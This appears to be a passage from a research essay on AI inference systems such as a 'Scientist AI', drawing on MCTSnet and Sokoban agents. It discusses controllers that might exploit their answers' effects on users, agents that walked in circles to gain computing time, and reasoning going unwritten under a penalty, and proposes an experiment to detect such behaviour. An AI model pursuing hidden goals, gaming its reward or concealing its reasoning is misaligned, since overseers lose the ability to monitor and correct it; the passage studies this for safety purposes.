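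MCTSnet also suggests that the designers might not need that reward, because a simulation policy that copied a prior did nearly as well as one trained for useful simulations. If inference works the same way, a generator trained to propose the statements that human experts usually consider might lose little accuracy, and it would have no reward of its own to pursue. But the accuracy gap could be larger, because proposing statements in ordinary language is a much more open task than choosing among a few Sokoban moves.

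The systems built for acting received corrective feedback that an inference system often lacks. When the 2017 metacontroller relied on a poor expert, the ship missed its target and the reward fell. An estimator that is wrong about whether someone was lying may never receive such feedback, and its generator would then learn from the same error.

No experiment so far has tested whether a controller trained only for accurate answers would exploit the effects of those answers on people. Researchers could test this with simulated users who choose their next question based on the last answer. They would train some controllers on each answer separately and others on whole sessions, then change how the users respond and retrain. The controllers trained on separate answers should keep choosing the same statements. If they didn't, something other than the stated reward would be leading them to take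 their effects on users into account.

A controller can have more choices than its designers list, as the Sokoban agents did when they walked in circles to gain computing time. A controller that can only name a statement or stop has few such unlisted choices, but a generator that writes free text has many. The Scientist AI relies partly on written reasoning to make hidden goals easier to find, and a penalty on that reasoning could cause some of it to go unwritten, as Paglieri and colleagues suspected had happened with their agent's plans.
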